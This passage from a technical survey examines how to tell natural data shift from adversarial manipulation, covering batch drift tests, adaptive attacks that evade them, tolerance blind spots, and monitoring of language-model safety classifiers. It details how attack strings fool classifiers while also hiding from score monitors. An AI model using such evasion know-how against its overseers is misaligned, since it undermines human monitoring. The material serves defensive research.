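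Natural shift can also produce the two marks. A foggy photograph can leave a classifier undecided between two classes, and a camera that always photographs the same street produces tightly clustered features. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether natural shift changes these statistics as much as an attack does.

### A direct comparison with natural shift

For natural shift, the test used CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs that other researchers had collected to resemble CIFAR-10. For manipulation, Zhou and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images with PGD at 4/255. They drew 30 reference sets of 100 images, tested 100 batches of 50 images against each set, and reported the two statistics separately. The last column shows the result after they raised the threshold so that only 1% of natural batches caused an alarm.

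| Statistic | Natural batches flagged | Attacked batches flagged | Attacked batches flagged, with 1% false alarms on natural shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread (VD) | 9.75% | 100% | 99.93% |
| Instability (PCD) | 7.77% | 100% | 99.57% |

Both statistics respond to natural shift, since their false-alarm rates exceed the intended 5%, but they respond far more strongly to the attack. This is good evidence that optimized images can have detectable features that naturally shifted images lack. In earlier work by Kulinski and colleagues, however, natural trends in sensor data almost completely hid the simulated attacks.

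The conditions of this comparison favored the test, however. CIFAR-10.1 is a mild shift, since the new photographs show the same ten kinds of object in the same format. The attacker altered every image in the batch and did not try to evade the test. Operators would also need examples of the natural shift they want to tolerate to set the higher threshold, and they may not have any until the shift occurs.

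### Harsher natural shifts

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) tests a different detector against stronger changes. The detector judges each image separately, using the classifier's layers. Small additional networks, trained only on ordinary images, reconstruct the values in the middle layers from those in the last layer. An attack tends to produce large errors in one or a few layers, whereas ordinary images produce errors of similar size throughout. A second score measures how much the prediction changes when the image is slightly transformed, relative to how much the features change.

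The researchers set a threshold that should flag 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and applied it to images with various harmless changes. They then recalculated the threshold for each change, using images altered in the same way.

| Harmless change | Flagged with the original threshold | Flagged after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
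| Random noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

With a threshold set for the same 5% rate, the detector flagged 85% to 99% of images altered by four standard attacks at 8/255. An alarm is therefore strong evidence of an attack if the only other possible cause is a change in brightness, but almost no evidence if the images might be pixelated. A company that switched to a cheaper camera or compressed its images more heavily could see nearly as many alarms as during an attack.

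Yun and colleagues also tested the detector on images with random noise. With noise of up to 8/255, the same limit as for the attacks, it flagged only 4.5% of the images, and at 32/255 it flagged 17.5%. They kept only images whose predicted class the noise did not change, which probably made the sample look more stable than noisy images in general. Even so, the gap between 4.5% for noise and at least 85% for attacks suggests that the detector responds to the direction of a change as well as its size, since random noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose.

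*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) also tests a detector on noisy images. With Gaussian noise, it reports an accuracy of 96.4%, a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.96. If half of the test images were attacks, about 3% of the noisy ones caused a false alarm. The paper concludes that the detector does not mistake natural corruptions for attacks, but it gives results only for noise. The benchmark it uses also includes blur, fog, snow, pixelation and compression. Blur and pixelation had very different effects in the experiments of Yun and colleagues, so good results on one kind of corruption are weak evidence of good results on the others.

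New groups of users can cause similar problems. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model give answers it would normally refuse. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection, then tested the detectors on prompts from real users. One detector, which examines the model's internal activity, flagged 12% to 27% of the harmless user prompts, depending on the language model. Because the threshold was set using 200 prompts, chance alone could have raised the true rate above 5%, but rarely above about 8%, so most of the excess came from the difference between the two groups of prompts.

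### The price of recalibration

Recalibration brought the false-alarm rate back to about 5% in each of Yun and colleagues' tests, but it can let more attacks through. In their related analysis, a threshold set using only cropped images flagged 5% of cropped images, but 27% of mirrored and 22% of noisy ones. A threshold based on all three kinds of change flagged between 4% and 6% of each, but the share of attacks detected fell from 96% to 88%. This analysis used a score that requires the original version of each altered image, which a deployed monitor would not have, so it does not predict how large the tradeoff would be in practice. Tehabsim and colleagues similarly found that recalibrating on real users' prompts controlled false alarms but revealed whole families of jailbreaks that the detectors mostly missed.

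An attacker can also interfere with recalibration. The guarantee behind these thresholds requires the calibration data to be harmless and to resemble future harmless data. Suppose operators recalibrate on 1,000 recent images, of which 100 are attacks that score higher than every harmless image. A threshold that flags the top 5% will then lie in the middle of the attacks' scores, so it will miss about half of similar attacks and raise almost no false alarms. The operators might take the lack of false alarms as a sign that the recalibration went well.

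As with retraining, operators need to know what caused a shift before they recalibrate, but they were relying on the detector to identify the cause. They can avoid this circular dependence by collecting calibration images through a channel they control, for example by photographing known objects with the new camera.

### When attacks make up only part of a batch

Batch tests can detect small differences because they combine evidence from many images, but ordinary images in the batch weaken that evidence. Zhou and colleagues varied the share of images altered by PGD at 8/255, using a reference set of 100 images. The table gives the share of batches that USAD flagged.

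| Share of images attacked | Batch of 50 | Batch of 100 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 84% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 27% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 11% | 11% |
| 1% | 4% (no image attacked) | 9% | 7% |

When 1% of the images were attacked, the test raised an alarm only slightly more often than its false-alarm rate of 5%, even with batches of 1,000. The MMD tests in the same experiment did worse when 5% or 10% of the images were attacked, and none was reliable at 1% or 2%.

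The theory behind the method explains why larger batches help so little. The number of batches that the test misses depends on three quantities multiplied together:

N × η² × Δ², where N = nm / (n + m)

Here η is the share of attacked images, Δ is how strongly a fully attacked batch would differ from ordinary data, n is the size of the reference set and m is the size of the batch. If the share of attacked images halves, N must therefore be about four times as large to keep the same detection rate. With 100 reference images, N is 33 for a batch of 50 and 91 for a batch of 1,000, and it cannot exceed 100 for any batch size. Detecting a 5% share at the same 65% rate would take an N of about 133, so operators would need more reference images as well as a larger batch.

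A larger N also makes the test more sensitive to natural shift. Zhou and colleagues measured false alarms on CIFAR-10.1 with batches of 50, and the same formula implies that batches of 1,000 would produce more. A higher threshold would reduce these alarms, but it would hurt detection of diluted attacks most. PCD is a squared difference, so when a tenth of the images are attacked, it falls to about a hundredth of its value for a fully attacked batch. The two statistics kept more than 99% of their detections at a higher threshold, but that test used only fully attacked batches, so it does not show how many diluted attacks would still be detected.

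Combining the statistics does not always improve detection. With batches of 50 images, a fifth of them attacked with PGD at 4/255, the spread statistic alone detected 78% of batches and the combined test detected 35%. The instability statistic detected only 7%, so including it added mostly noise.

A batch alarm also does not identify which images are suspicious. An analyst can split the two statistics into a contribution from each image and examine the largest contributors first, but the guarantee on false alarms applies only to the batch.

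### Attackers who know the test

An adaptive attacker can try to fool the classifier and keep the test statistic small at the same time. Zhou and colleagues gave PGD both objectives and aimed each attack at the statistic the defender was using. The perturbation limit was again 4/255, and they attacked every image in the batch.

| Defender's test | Ordinary attack, 10 images | Adaptive attack, 10 images | Adaptive attack, 50 images |
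|---|---|---|---|
| Spread (VD) | 100% | 19% | 61% |
| Instability (PCD) | 49% | 39% | 91% |
| Both (USAD) | 100% | 82% | 100% |

The spread statistic detected an ordinary attack better than instability under noise did, but it did worse against an adaptive attack. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker can suppress the change in spread fairly easily, but has more trouble making an image stable under noise while keeping it misclassified. If so, instability is the more useful signal in a security setting, because it is more closely tied to what makes the attack work.

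The combined test did much worse against an adaptive version of the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that achieves the attacker's goals. With batches of 50, the instability statistic detected 41.5% of attacked batches and USAD detected 44.8%. A recent detector that tests images one at a time detected none of the attacked images. The attacker's knowledge of the test may not be the only reason for these low rates, because very small changes are hard to detect even if the attacker ignores the test. When Zhou and colleagues ran the ordinary version of the attack with a limit of 1/255, the spread statistic detected only 51% of batches.

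A detection rate of 44.8% can still be useful against someone who has to attack repeatedly. If the outcomes were independent, an attacker would get ten batches past the test only about 0.3% of the time. But ten harmless batches would raise at least one false alarm about 40% of the time, and more often during a natural shift.

These experiments also cover only one kind of manipulation, in which an algorithm pushes an input across a class boundary and leaves marks on it. People leave no such marks when they show the classifier a genuine photograph in a misleading context, resubmit an old one, or make ordinary purchases with a stolen card. A batch without signs of optimization may therefore still contain deliberately chosen inputs.

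### Testing for closeness instead of equality

The tests so far check whether old and new data come from exactly the same distribution, so with enough data even a harmless shift can raise an alarm. Closeness testing instead checks whether the distance between the two distributions exceeds a tolerance ε. If it raises no alarm, it has not shown that the shift is larger than ε.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, developed such a test, and Zhou later led the work on USAD. They measure distance with a version of MMD that takes account of how tightly each set of data is clustered. If the kernel's largest value is 1, and s₁ and s₂ are the average similarities within the two sets, the distance is:

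NAMMD = MMD² / (4 − s₁ − s₂)

In the previous section's example of small and large payments that swapped between day and night, the squared MMD was 0.40 and the average similarity within each set was 0.57. The distance is 0.40 / 2.86, or 0.14. If the sets were more tightly clustered, with average similarities of 0.9 and the same MMD, the distance would be 0.18. The adjustment reflects the finding that tightly clustered sets are easier to tell apart at equal MMD.

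To choose the tolerance, operators can measure the distance between two datasets on which the model is known to work acceptably, such as photographs from two cameras that both give good results. If they have no such pair, they can add increasing amounts of noise to one dataset and base the tolerance on the largest amount they still consider negligible.

A permutation test cannot set the threshold here, because it requires old and new data to be interchangeable when nothing is wrong, and closeness testing allows them to differ. Zhou and colleagues instead use the approximately normal distribution that the measured distance has when the true distance is exactly ε. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is:

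ε + 1.645σ / √m

Here m is the number of inputs in each sample and σ describes how much the measured distance varies. With a tolerance of 0.10 and σ of 0.4, the threshold is 0.166 for 100 inputs and 0.116 for 1,600. Detecting a distance of 0.12 takes about four times as much data as detecting 0.14, because 0.12 exceeds the tolerance by half as much.

### What an attacker gains from the tolerance

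The tolerance applies to any shift, whether natural or deliberate. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues set the tolerance to the distance between CIFAR-10 and a copy altered by PGD at 4/255, then tested copies altered by weaker and stronger attacks. They did this to check whether the test could rank attacks by strength, which it did better than ordinary MMD. But a monitor with this tolerance would accept an attack at 4/255, the same strength that USAD detected in every batch.

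An attacker who controls only part of the data can stay within the tolerance by limiting that part. If the rest of the data have not shifted, the squared MMD is proportional to the square of the attacker's share. Suppose a fully attacked batch would have a squared MMD of 0.40 and the operators tolerate 0.004. The attacker can then supply up to 10% of the inputs, because 0.1² × 0.40 = 0.004. A test for equality would detect this attack with enough data, but a closeness test would treat it as acceptable no matter how much data the operators collect.

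The tolerance therefore creates a limited blind spot, like that of the residual test on a power grid. A natural shift in the same direction as the attack uses up part of the tolerance, as with the bank's allowance for foreign purchases in December, while a shift in the opposite direction lets the attacker make a larger change without being detected.

A small distance does not guarantee a small effect on the model. In Yun and colleagues' experiments, PGD at 8/255 cut a classifier's accuracy from 92% to zero, while random noise of the same maximum size left many predictions unchanged. Operators who set a tolerance because the model performs well under a natural shift of that size have not shown that it performs well under an equally large attack.

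The statistic determines how many attacks a test misses when it is set to tolerate natural shift. On Grosse and colleagues' digits, tolerating blur would have meant tolerating all the attacks, because MMD responded more to blur than to the attacks. On CIFAR-10.1, tolerating 99% of natural batches lost less than half a percent of detections, because spread and instability hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues suggest building a formal closeness test on these two statistics but have not done so. Such a test would still depend on where the examples of acceptable shift come from. If operators take them from last month's live traffic, any attacks in that traffic will affect the tolerance.

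## Monitoring the safety classifiers of language models

A safety classifier is a model that checks requests to a language model, or its answers, for content the developer wants to block. It typically gives each text a score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and the system intervenes if the score passes a threshold. The system can refuse the request or handle it another way. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a request that sets off the biology classifiers of the company's Fable 5 model goes to a less capable model.

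Running a large classifier on every request takes a lot of compute, so companies often put a smaller one in front of it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design in which a small classifier passes suspicious traffic to a larger one. During a one-month trial on live traffic, the small classifier passed on about 5.5% of all requests, and the system refused 0.05% of all requests.

### Why the traffic changes

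Suppose a nursing school gives its students access to a chatbot. The safety classifier may score their legitimate questions about overdoses and infections at 0.3, while most earlier requests scored close to zero. News of an epidemic can raise scores in the same way for a week, and a launch in a new country brings in languages that were rare in the classifier's training data.

The length of requests also matters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's classifiers, measures false alarms separately on short prompts, multi-turn conversations and long inputs. *Exstill* (2026), which reviews how leading companies screen traffic, reports that moving from short inputs to long ones was the hardest part of that work.

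Some changes could be either natural or deliberate. A new nickname for a drug may spread because teenagers like it or because dealers chose it to get past filters, and the classifier receives the same word in both cases.

The company can also cause a shift itself. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier to let more harmless questions through, which reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Someone watching a dashboard could mistake a drop of that size for a decline in biology questions or a very successful new attack.

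### Monitoring the scores

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a monitor on four classifiers. The monitor uses the KS test to compare a classifier's last 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. Two of the classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, are small models that Leong trained further for this task. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are about a hundred times larger.

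Each test stream consisted of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of one of five other kinds, including prompts with attack strings, which are meaningless-looking sequences that an algorithm builds to lower a classifier's score. There were 800 runs in total, with 20 random orderings and two window lengths. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without a shift, recorded the highest value of the test statistic in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

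Leong counted a detection as valid only if the monitor raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. By this measure, the monitor succeeded in 694 runs (86.8%). It eventually raised an alarm in every shifted stream, so the other 106 runs failed because of early or false alarms. With the 100-score window, valid alarms came on average 39.7 prompts after the shift began. The table gives the average delay for both windows together.

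| New prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded harmful prompts | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Prompts in Singlish, Singapore's mixed English | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long texts containing a harmful passage | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Jailbreaks from public collections | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Prompts with attack strings | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

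These alarms show that the scores changed, but not why. Most of the new prompts were harmful and all the reference prompts were harmless, so the monitor would have raised an alarm even if the classifier had correctly blocked every new prompt. The monitor also reacted to harmless text. Leong's software cut every prompt to its first 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 long texts. For those texts, the classifiers scored only the ordinary text that was left, yet DeBERTa's monitor raised an alarm about as quickly as it did for real jailbreaks.

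The speed of an alarm is also a poor clue to whether a shift is natural or deliberate. Attack strings caused the fastest alarms with Llama Guard and the slowest with DeBERTa.

### Mixed traffic and diluted attacks

The reference prompts in these tests came from a single dataset, whereas real users write code, stories and long conversations. Leong therefore built a mixture of 3,768 harmless prompts from five kinds of public data and scored them with DeBERTa. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

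Creative writing was the main cause of the false alarms. DeBERTa scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe. Leong removed those prompts before the test, but the remaining creative prompts still had unusual scores. Real traffic would include prompts like those Leong removed, so it could cause even more false alarms before recalibration.

The monitor is also weak against attacks that make up a small share of traffic. In simulations with DeBERTa's scores, new prompts had to make up 20% of the stream before the KS monitor detected them in at least 80% of runs. A CUSUM, which adds up small deviations, needed only 4% but took about 930 prompts to detect them. It isn't clear that the CUSUM would work in practice. In one run on the mixed harmless traffic, its false-alarm rate rose to nearly 100%, while in another it hardly changed, and Leong did not find out why.

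Successful attacks are even harder to detect from the scores. Leong took 22 attack strings that had fooled DeBERTa and sent only those prompts through the monitor after the shift. DeBERTa's own monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs. A successful attack string gives a harmful prompt a score of about 0.01, close to that of an ordinary harmless prompt, so the same low score that gets the prompt past the classifier also hides it from the monitor. The exact rate is uncertain with only 22 examples, but any monitor that uses only the attacked classifier's scores has this weakness.

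### Comparing two classifiers

A second safety classifier can help distinguish natural shift from manipulation. If a new topic raises both classifiers' scores, they still agree, but an attack designed to fool only one classifier may leave the other's score high.

Leong added attack strings designed for DeBERTa to 100 harmful prompts, and DeBERTa then scored 49 of them as safe. Leong compared these scores with Llama Guard's and raised an alarm if the difference was larger than it was for 95% of ordinary inputs. This caught 37 of the 49. Comparing DeBERTa with Text-Moderation instead caught 46, although the two have the same architecture. Using both comparisons caught 48 but would also raise more false alarms.

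Strange text might make any two classifiers disagree, so Leong repeated the test with random strings of the same length. These caused an alarm in 12.2% of cases, and successful attack strings were about six times as likely to cause one. Pairs of classifiers that did not include DeBERTa disagreed about as much on attack strings as on random ones. Both results suggest that the disagreement comes mainly from the attack on DeBERTa, not from the text being unfamiliar.

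Random strings are only one kind of unfamiliar text, and Leong did not measure how often new slang or a new group of users makes the classifiers disagree. The alarm also does not depend on which score is higher. If DeBERTa wrongly scored a crime story as harmful and Llama Guard scored it as safe, the difference could be as large as in an attack. A stricter rule would raise an alarm only if DeBERTa scores a text as safe and Llama Guard scores it as harmful.

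Leong used that rule with general-purpose language models as the second classifier. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini gave high scores to 41 of the 49 prompts that had fooled DeBERTa, and to 7 of 1,000 harmless ones. Adding the attack strings hardly changed the average score, so the model was apparently responding to the harmful request itself. When Leong translated the prompts into Spanish, detection fell from 84% to 63%. A company that gains many Spanish-speaking users could therefore lose some of its protection without anyone attacking the monitor.

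Disagreement between the classifiers does not reveal harmful content that both detect. In a separate test, Leong used GPT-4o mini as the first classifier and GPT-4.1 as the second, and only 1 of 50 harmful prompts caused an alarm. The two models' average scores were 0.81 and 0.78, so in most cases there was no successful evasion to detect. An attacker who can study both classifiers in detail can often get a prompt past both, which causes no alarm because both classify it as safe.

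Leong combines the score monitor and the second classifier in a set of suggested responses. It works like the fault signatures of control engineers.

| Score monitor | First classifier | Second classifier | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Harmful | Harmful | Investigate drift and label a sample |
| No alarm | Safe | Harmful, score of at least 0.99 | Escalate as suspected evasion |
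| No alarm | Safe | Harmful, lower score | Send to a human reviewer |
| Alarm | Safe | Harmful | Block or escalate as a likely attack |
| No alarm | Safe | Safe | Follow the first classifier |

Leong describes these responses as heuristics that still need validation. They also don't cover the case where the score monitor raises an alarm but both classifiers score the prompts as safe. A harmless new topic would produce this pattern, and so could an attack that evades both classifiers.

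### When the monitor stops working

A monitor can fail without producing an alarm or error message. Leong found an example while testing reasoning models, which write hidden intermediate text before they answer. This hidden text counts toward the limit on a reply's length, which is measured in tokens (short pieces of text). With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used all 16 on hidden text, and none returned a valid score for any of 100 prompts. With a limit of 500, each returned 99 or 100 valid scores and separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly.

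Leong's software scored an empty reply as 1, the highest level of danger. As a result, 12 of 31 models in an early test seemed to rate every prompt as dangerous, and Leong at first suspected that their training had made them overcautious. Software that scored empty replies as safe would have let every attack through.

Testing such a monitor on simple prompts may not reveal the fault. Leong fitted the share of valid scores from o3 with this curve, where T is the token limit:

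P = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(T − T₅₀)))

T₅₀ is the token limit at which half the replies are valid, and k measures how steeply the share of valid replies rises with the limit. For simple harmless prompts, T₅₀ was 46 and k was 0.173. For harmful prompts with attack strings, T₅₀ was 117 and k was 0.047. At a limit of 80 tokens, the curve predicts a valid score for more than 99% of the harmless prompts but only about 15% of the attacks, so engineers who tested the monitor only with everyday questions would wrongly conclude that it worked.

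The attack prompts were also longer, and Leong's test does not separate the effect of length from the effect of harmful content. If longer prompts cause more empty replies, the number would also rise when honest users start pasting in longer documents. An increase in empty replies is therefore a reason to check the monitor, but it is weak evidence of an attack.

Treating a missing score as a fault avoids wrongly assuming that the input is either harmless or harmful. *HydroJEV* (2026) applies this principle in a monitor that distinguishes faults from cyberattacks in water networks. If a call to the first-stage model fails, the monitor always sends the case to a second model for review instead of treating it as harmless.

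Automatic corrections can fail silently too. Leong's system gives each prompt a set of possible labels that should include the correct one 90% of the time, and makes no decision if the set contains both labels or neither. After a drift alarm, it gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic. For three of the four classifiers, old and new prompts differed so much in the classifier's internal features that every old example got the same minimum weight, and the correction had almost no effect. Compressing the features to 32 numbers largely solved this for public jailbreaks. With Llama Guard, for example, the share of sets that included the correct label rose from 55.5% to 88.5%.

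A routine update to the language model can also break a classifier that uses the model's internal features. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated such updates by adding noise to the features. Performance collapsed once the features had moved by 1% to 2%. At the largest change tested, only 36% of the classifier's high-confidence predictions were correct. The paper recommends retraining the classifier whenever the language model changes and testing it on labeled examples before release.

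Sometimes the classifier doesn't run at all. Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on the human feedback platforms where about 50,000 people evaluated models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an account of the company's August 2026 risk report. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so the exchanges never reached a reviewer.

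A monitor of classifier scores could not have detected this gap, because it would have received no scores from those platforms. Comparing request and score counts would have shown 133 million requests and no scores. This comparison is a simple residual test, and changes in what users write about do not affect it.

Searches of stored data can have similar gaps. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while collecting data for the outside evaluator METR, staff discovered other transcripts with internet access that the search had left out. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, and the company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

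### Drift that matters for safety

Many of the changes that a working monitor detects don't affect safety, while a dangerous change may barely affect the overall traffic. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for classifiers that detect toxic comments. The system runs five kinds of monitor side by side and updates the classifier if any of them exceeds its threshold.

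One monitor compares the overall wording of old and new comments, using short sequences of characters. Another tracks attacks on people's identity, such as their religion or ethnicity. A third measures the classifier's uncertainty by its entropy, which is 1 for a toxicity score of 0.5 and falls to 0.47 for 0.9. The fourth tracks how toxic the classifier predicts comments to be, and the last measures the toxic comments the classifier misses as a share of all comments.

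Xin and colleagues tested the system on two shifts. In the first, they trained a classifier on older comments from the Civil Comments collection and applied it to comments from 2017. In the second, they trained a classifier on the Jigsaw collection and applied it to DynaHate, which contains examples that people wrote to be difficult for classifiers. The table shows the main measurements, with alarms in bold.

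| Monitor | Threshold | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall wording | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Share of identity attacks | 0.005 | **+0.033** | No data |
| Uncertainty | 0.03 | +0.007 | **+0.219** |
| Average predicted toxicity | 0.03 | −0.001 | **+0.141** |
| Share of comments that are toxic and missed | 0.005 | **+0.012** | **+0.131** |

In Civil Comments, the overall wording changed little, but identity attacks became more common and the classifier missed more toxic comments. A monitor that tracked only wording would have missed this change. Its threshold was high, though, since it raised no alarm even for DynaHate, a different collection written partly to defeat classifiers. A threshold of 0.25 would have caught the shift to DynaHate, but not the one in Civil Comments.

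The experiments show that the specialized monitors can detect harmful drift. They do not test whether the monitors ignore harmless drift, in which the wording changes a great deal but safety is unaffected. The monitor that tracks missed comments also needs correct labels. Xin and colleagues had these from the start, but a live service has to wait for reviewers to supply them or use substitutes such as disagreement between models.

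Uncertainty rose on DynaHate but not on Civil Comments. The rise could be due to manipulation or to the different source of the comments, since the DynaHate test changed both.

After an alarm, DriftGuard retrains the classifier on 800 examples that it selects rather than samples at random. It favors toxic comments that the classifier is likely to miss, but also includes harmless comments that the classifier tends to flag and comments the classifier is uncertain about. Retraining on these examples raised the share of toxic comments detected from 84.5% to 87.8% on Civil Comments and from 71.1% to 85.2% on DynaHate. Retraining on random examples, half of them toxic, raised it to 85.0% and 81.7%, respectively.

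Although the update improved results on DynaHate, the published accuracy figures imply that it raised the share of harmless comments wrongly flagged from about 63% to 71%. The comparison with random examples is also uncertain. Retraining on random examples detected a smaller share of toxic comments, yet the paper reports that it missed fewer of them as a share of all comments, and both can't be true on the same test data.

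DriftGuard does not test whether a shift is deliberate. If attackers supplied the new comments and reviewers mislabeled them, those comments could have extra influence on the update, because DriftGuard prioritizes comments that the classifier probably missed.

### Reviewing alerts from live traffic

No company can have people read every alert. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests a day and 100 attacks that fool its first classifier. At the rates Leong measured for GPT-4o mini, a second classifier would catch about 84 of the attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only about 1.2% of its alarms would come from attacks.

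Companies therefore automate much of the sorting. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content to send to its slower, reasoning-based classifier, and sometimes runs the slower one after the user has received an answer. This saves time, but an attack that fools the small classifiers never reaches the better one.

*SIRF* (2026) describes a content-control system that sorts an earlier model's alerts into three groups. It escalates cases that it is very confident are bad (about 10% of alerts), releases those it is very confident are good, and leaves the rest under the restrictions set by the earlier model. This caution works only while the system's confidence is reliable, and the simulated model updates showed that it may not be after a shift.

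User appeals provide another check on automated decisions. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users and reversed about 1,700 bans, or roughly 3% of the number of appeals. This percentage isn't a false-alarm rate, because some wrongly banned users never appeal and some appeals come from users who broke the rules.

Developers can also use reviewed alerts to update the classifier. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes Anthropic's August 2026 safety policy, which commits the company to regularly updating its classifiers with data from monitoring, incident response and deliberate attempts to break its safeguards.

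In the review prompted by the gap on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, the sender of a message mattered more than its text. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message users sent during the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the contractor exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

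Knowing who sent the messages explained about 95% of the alerts. The text alone could not have explained them, since a contractor imitating an attacker may write the same thing as a real one. But according to the risk report, an attacker could probably have gotten a job at one of the company's vendors to take part in these exercises. The sample of 30 offers limited reassurance, because if 30 of the 378 transcripts had come from real attackers, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 8% of the time.

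## What the grid result means for judging alarms on AI systems

Anthropic's reviewers could explain most of their alerts because they knew who sent the messages. Without that knowledge, they would have faced the same problem as a power grid's control center, where false readings can exactly match a real change in demand. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, describes both situations.

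The rule is simplest with odds. If 1 anomalous batch of data in 100 comes from an attack, the odds of an attack are 1 to 99. New evidence changes them as follows:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under manipulation divided by its probability under natural change. If both causes produce the same observations equally often, the ratio is 1 and the odds of manipulation stay at 1 to 99. A better test on the same observations doesn't help, because each of its results is also equally likely under both causes. More observations of the same kind don't help either, because each one multiplies the odds by 1.

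A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were before the alarm, so the two causes need not be equally likely. If the odds of manipulation were 1 to 99, natural change is still by far the better guess. But that guess comes entirely from what the operators already believed, and if they were wrong, they can't use the data to correct it.

The ratio can change when operators add a new kind of observation. In the earlier example, false readings make a town seem to use 20 megawatts more than it does. A phone call to the town's only large factory could reveal the deception, because a real increase would probably mean the factory had switched something on.

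### What carries over to AI systems

This reasoning doesn't depend on physics, so it also applies to a fraud classifier or a chatbot's safety filter. A phone's owner and a thief can use the same words to ask a chatbot how to unlock it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, list limited understanding of users' intentions as a gap in current monitoring. They cite Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to study how people use its models. Clio cannot determine for certain why someone made a request.

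Other parts of the grid result do not carry over. Grid engineers have equations for the grid, so they can calculate exactly which false readings their test will miss. A bank has no such equations for its customers. It has to estimate from past shifts how likely the new data would be if the shift were natural, and the next shift may be different.

AI models and many of their monitors are also nonlinear. In the linear model of a grid, an attack that leaves the residual unchanged still does so when it is made ten times larger, whatever state the grid is in. With a nonlinear monitor, a change that hides one altered photograph may expose another, so an attacker usually has to search for each attack separately. Algorithms such as PGD do this quickly, so nonlinearity makes attacks require more computation but does not rule them out.

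An attacker also has to achieve something. Thieves whose payments match a cardholder's usual ones in amount, time, shop and device can pass any test on those four features. But matching those payments limits what they can steal, and the cardholder will probably dispute the charges. A dispute would reveal the theft, though perhaps only weeks later and in data that the monitor doesn't use.

Attackers may know only part of the monitoring system, and even full knowledge does not guarantee success. In one of Leong's experiments, an attacker with complete access to two related safety classifiers got 11 of 20 harmful prompts past both. The likelihood ratio of an AI monitor is therefore often different from 1, but operators have to measure it, and the result holds only for attackers like those in the experiment.

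### How likely an alarm is to mean an attack

Suppose a drift detector has picked out 10,000 anomalous batches of images, of which 100 are attacks and 9,900 are natural shifts. The operators then apply the instability statistic of Zhou and colleagues to these batches. With a threshold that flagged 1% of naturally shifted batches, the statistic detected 99.57% of batches altered by PGD. At these rates, it would raise about 100 alarms on attacks and 99 on natural shifts, so about half of its alarms would be for attacks.

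The result is much worse if the attacker designs the attack to evade the test. The same statistic detected only 41.5% of batches from such an adaptive attack, and at its ordinary threshold it flagged 7.77% of naturally shifted batches. At those rates, it would raise about 42 alarms on attacks and 769 on natural shifts, so only about 5% of alarms would come from attacks. This 5% is illustrative, not measured, because the two rates come from separate experiments.

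The likelihood ratio of an alarm is about 100 (99.57 / 1) in the first case and about 5.3 (41.5 / 7.77) in the second. The table shows the probability of an attack for other starting assumptions.

| Share of anomalous batches that are attacks | After an alarm (99.57% and 1%) | After an alarm (41.5% and 7.77%) | After no alarm (41.5% and 7.77%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 50% | 5% | 0.6% |
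| 5% | 84% | 22% | 3% |
| 10% | 92% | 37% | 7% |

When attacks are rare, reducing false alarms matters more than catching the last few attacks. A test that detects every attack and flags 1% of natural shifts has a likelihood ratio of 100, the highest possible at that false-alarm rate. If 1 batch in 100 is an attack, operators need a ratio of 891 to be 90% sure that a flagged batch is an attack, so the test can flag at most one in 891 natural shifts. Zhou and colleagues similarly note that finding rare attacks requires a false-alarm rate well below the share of attacks.

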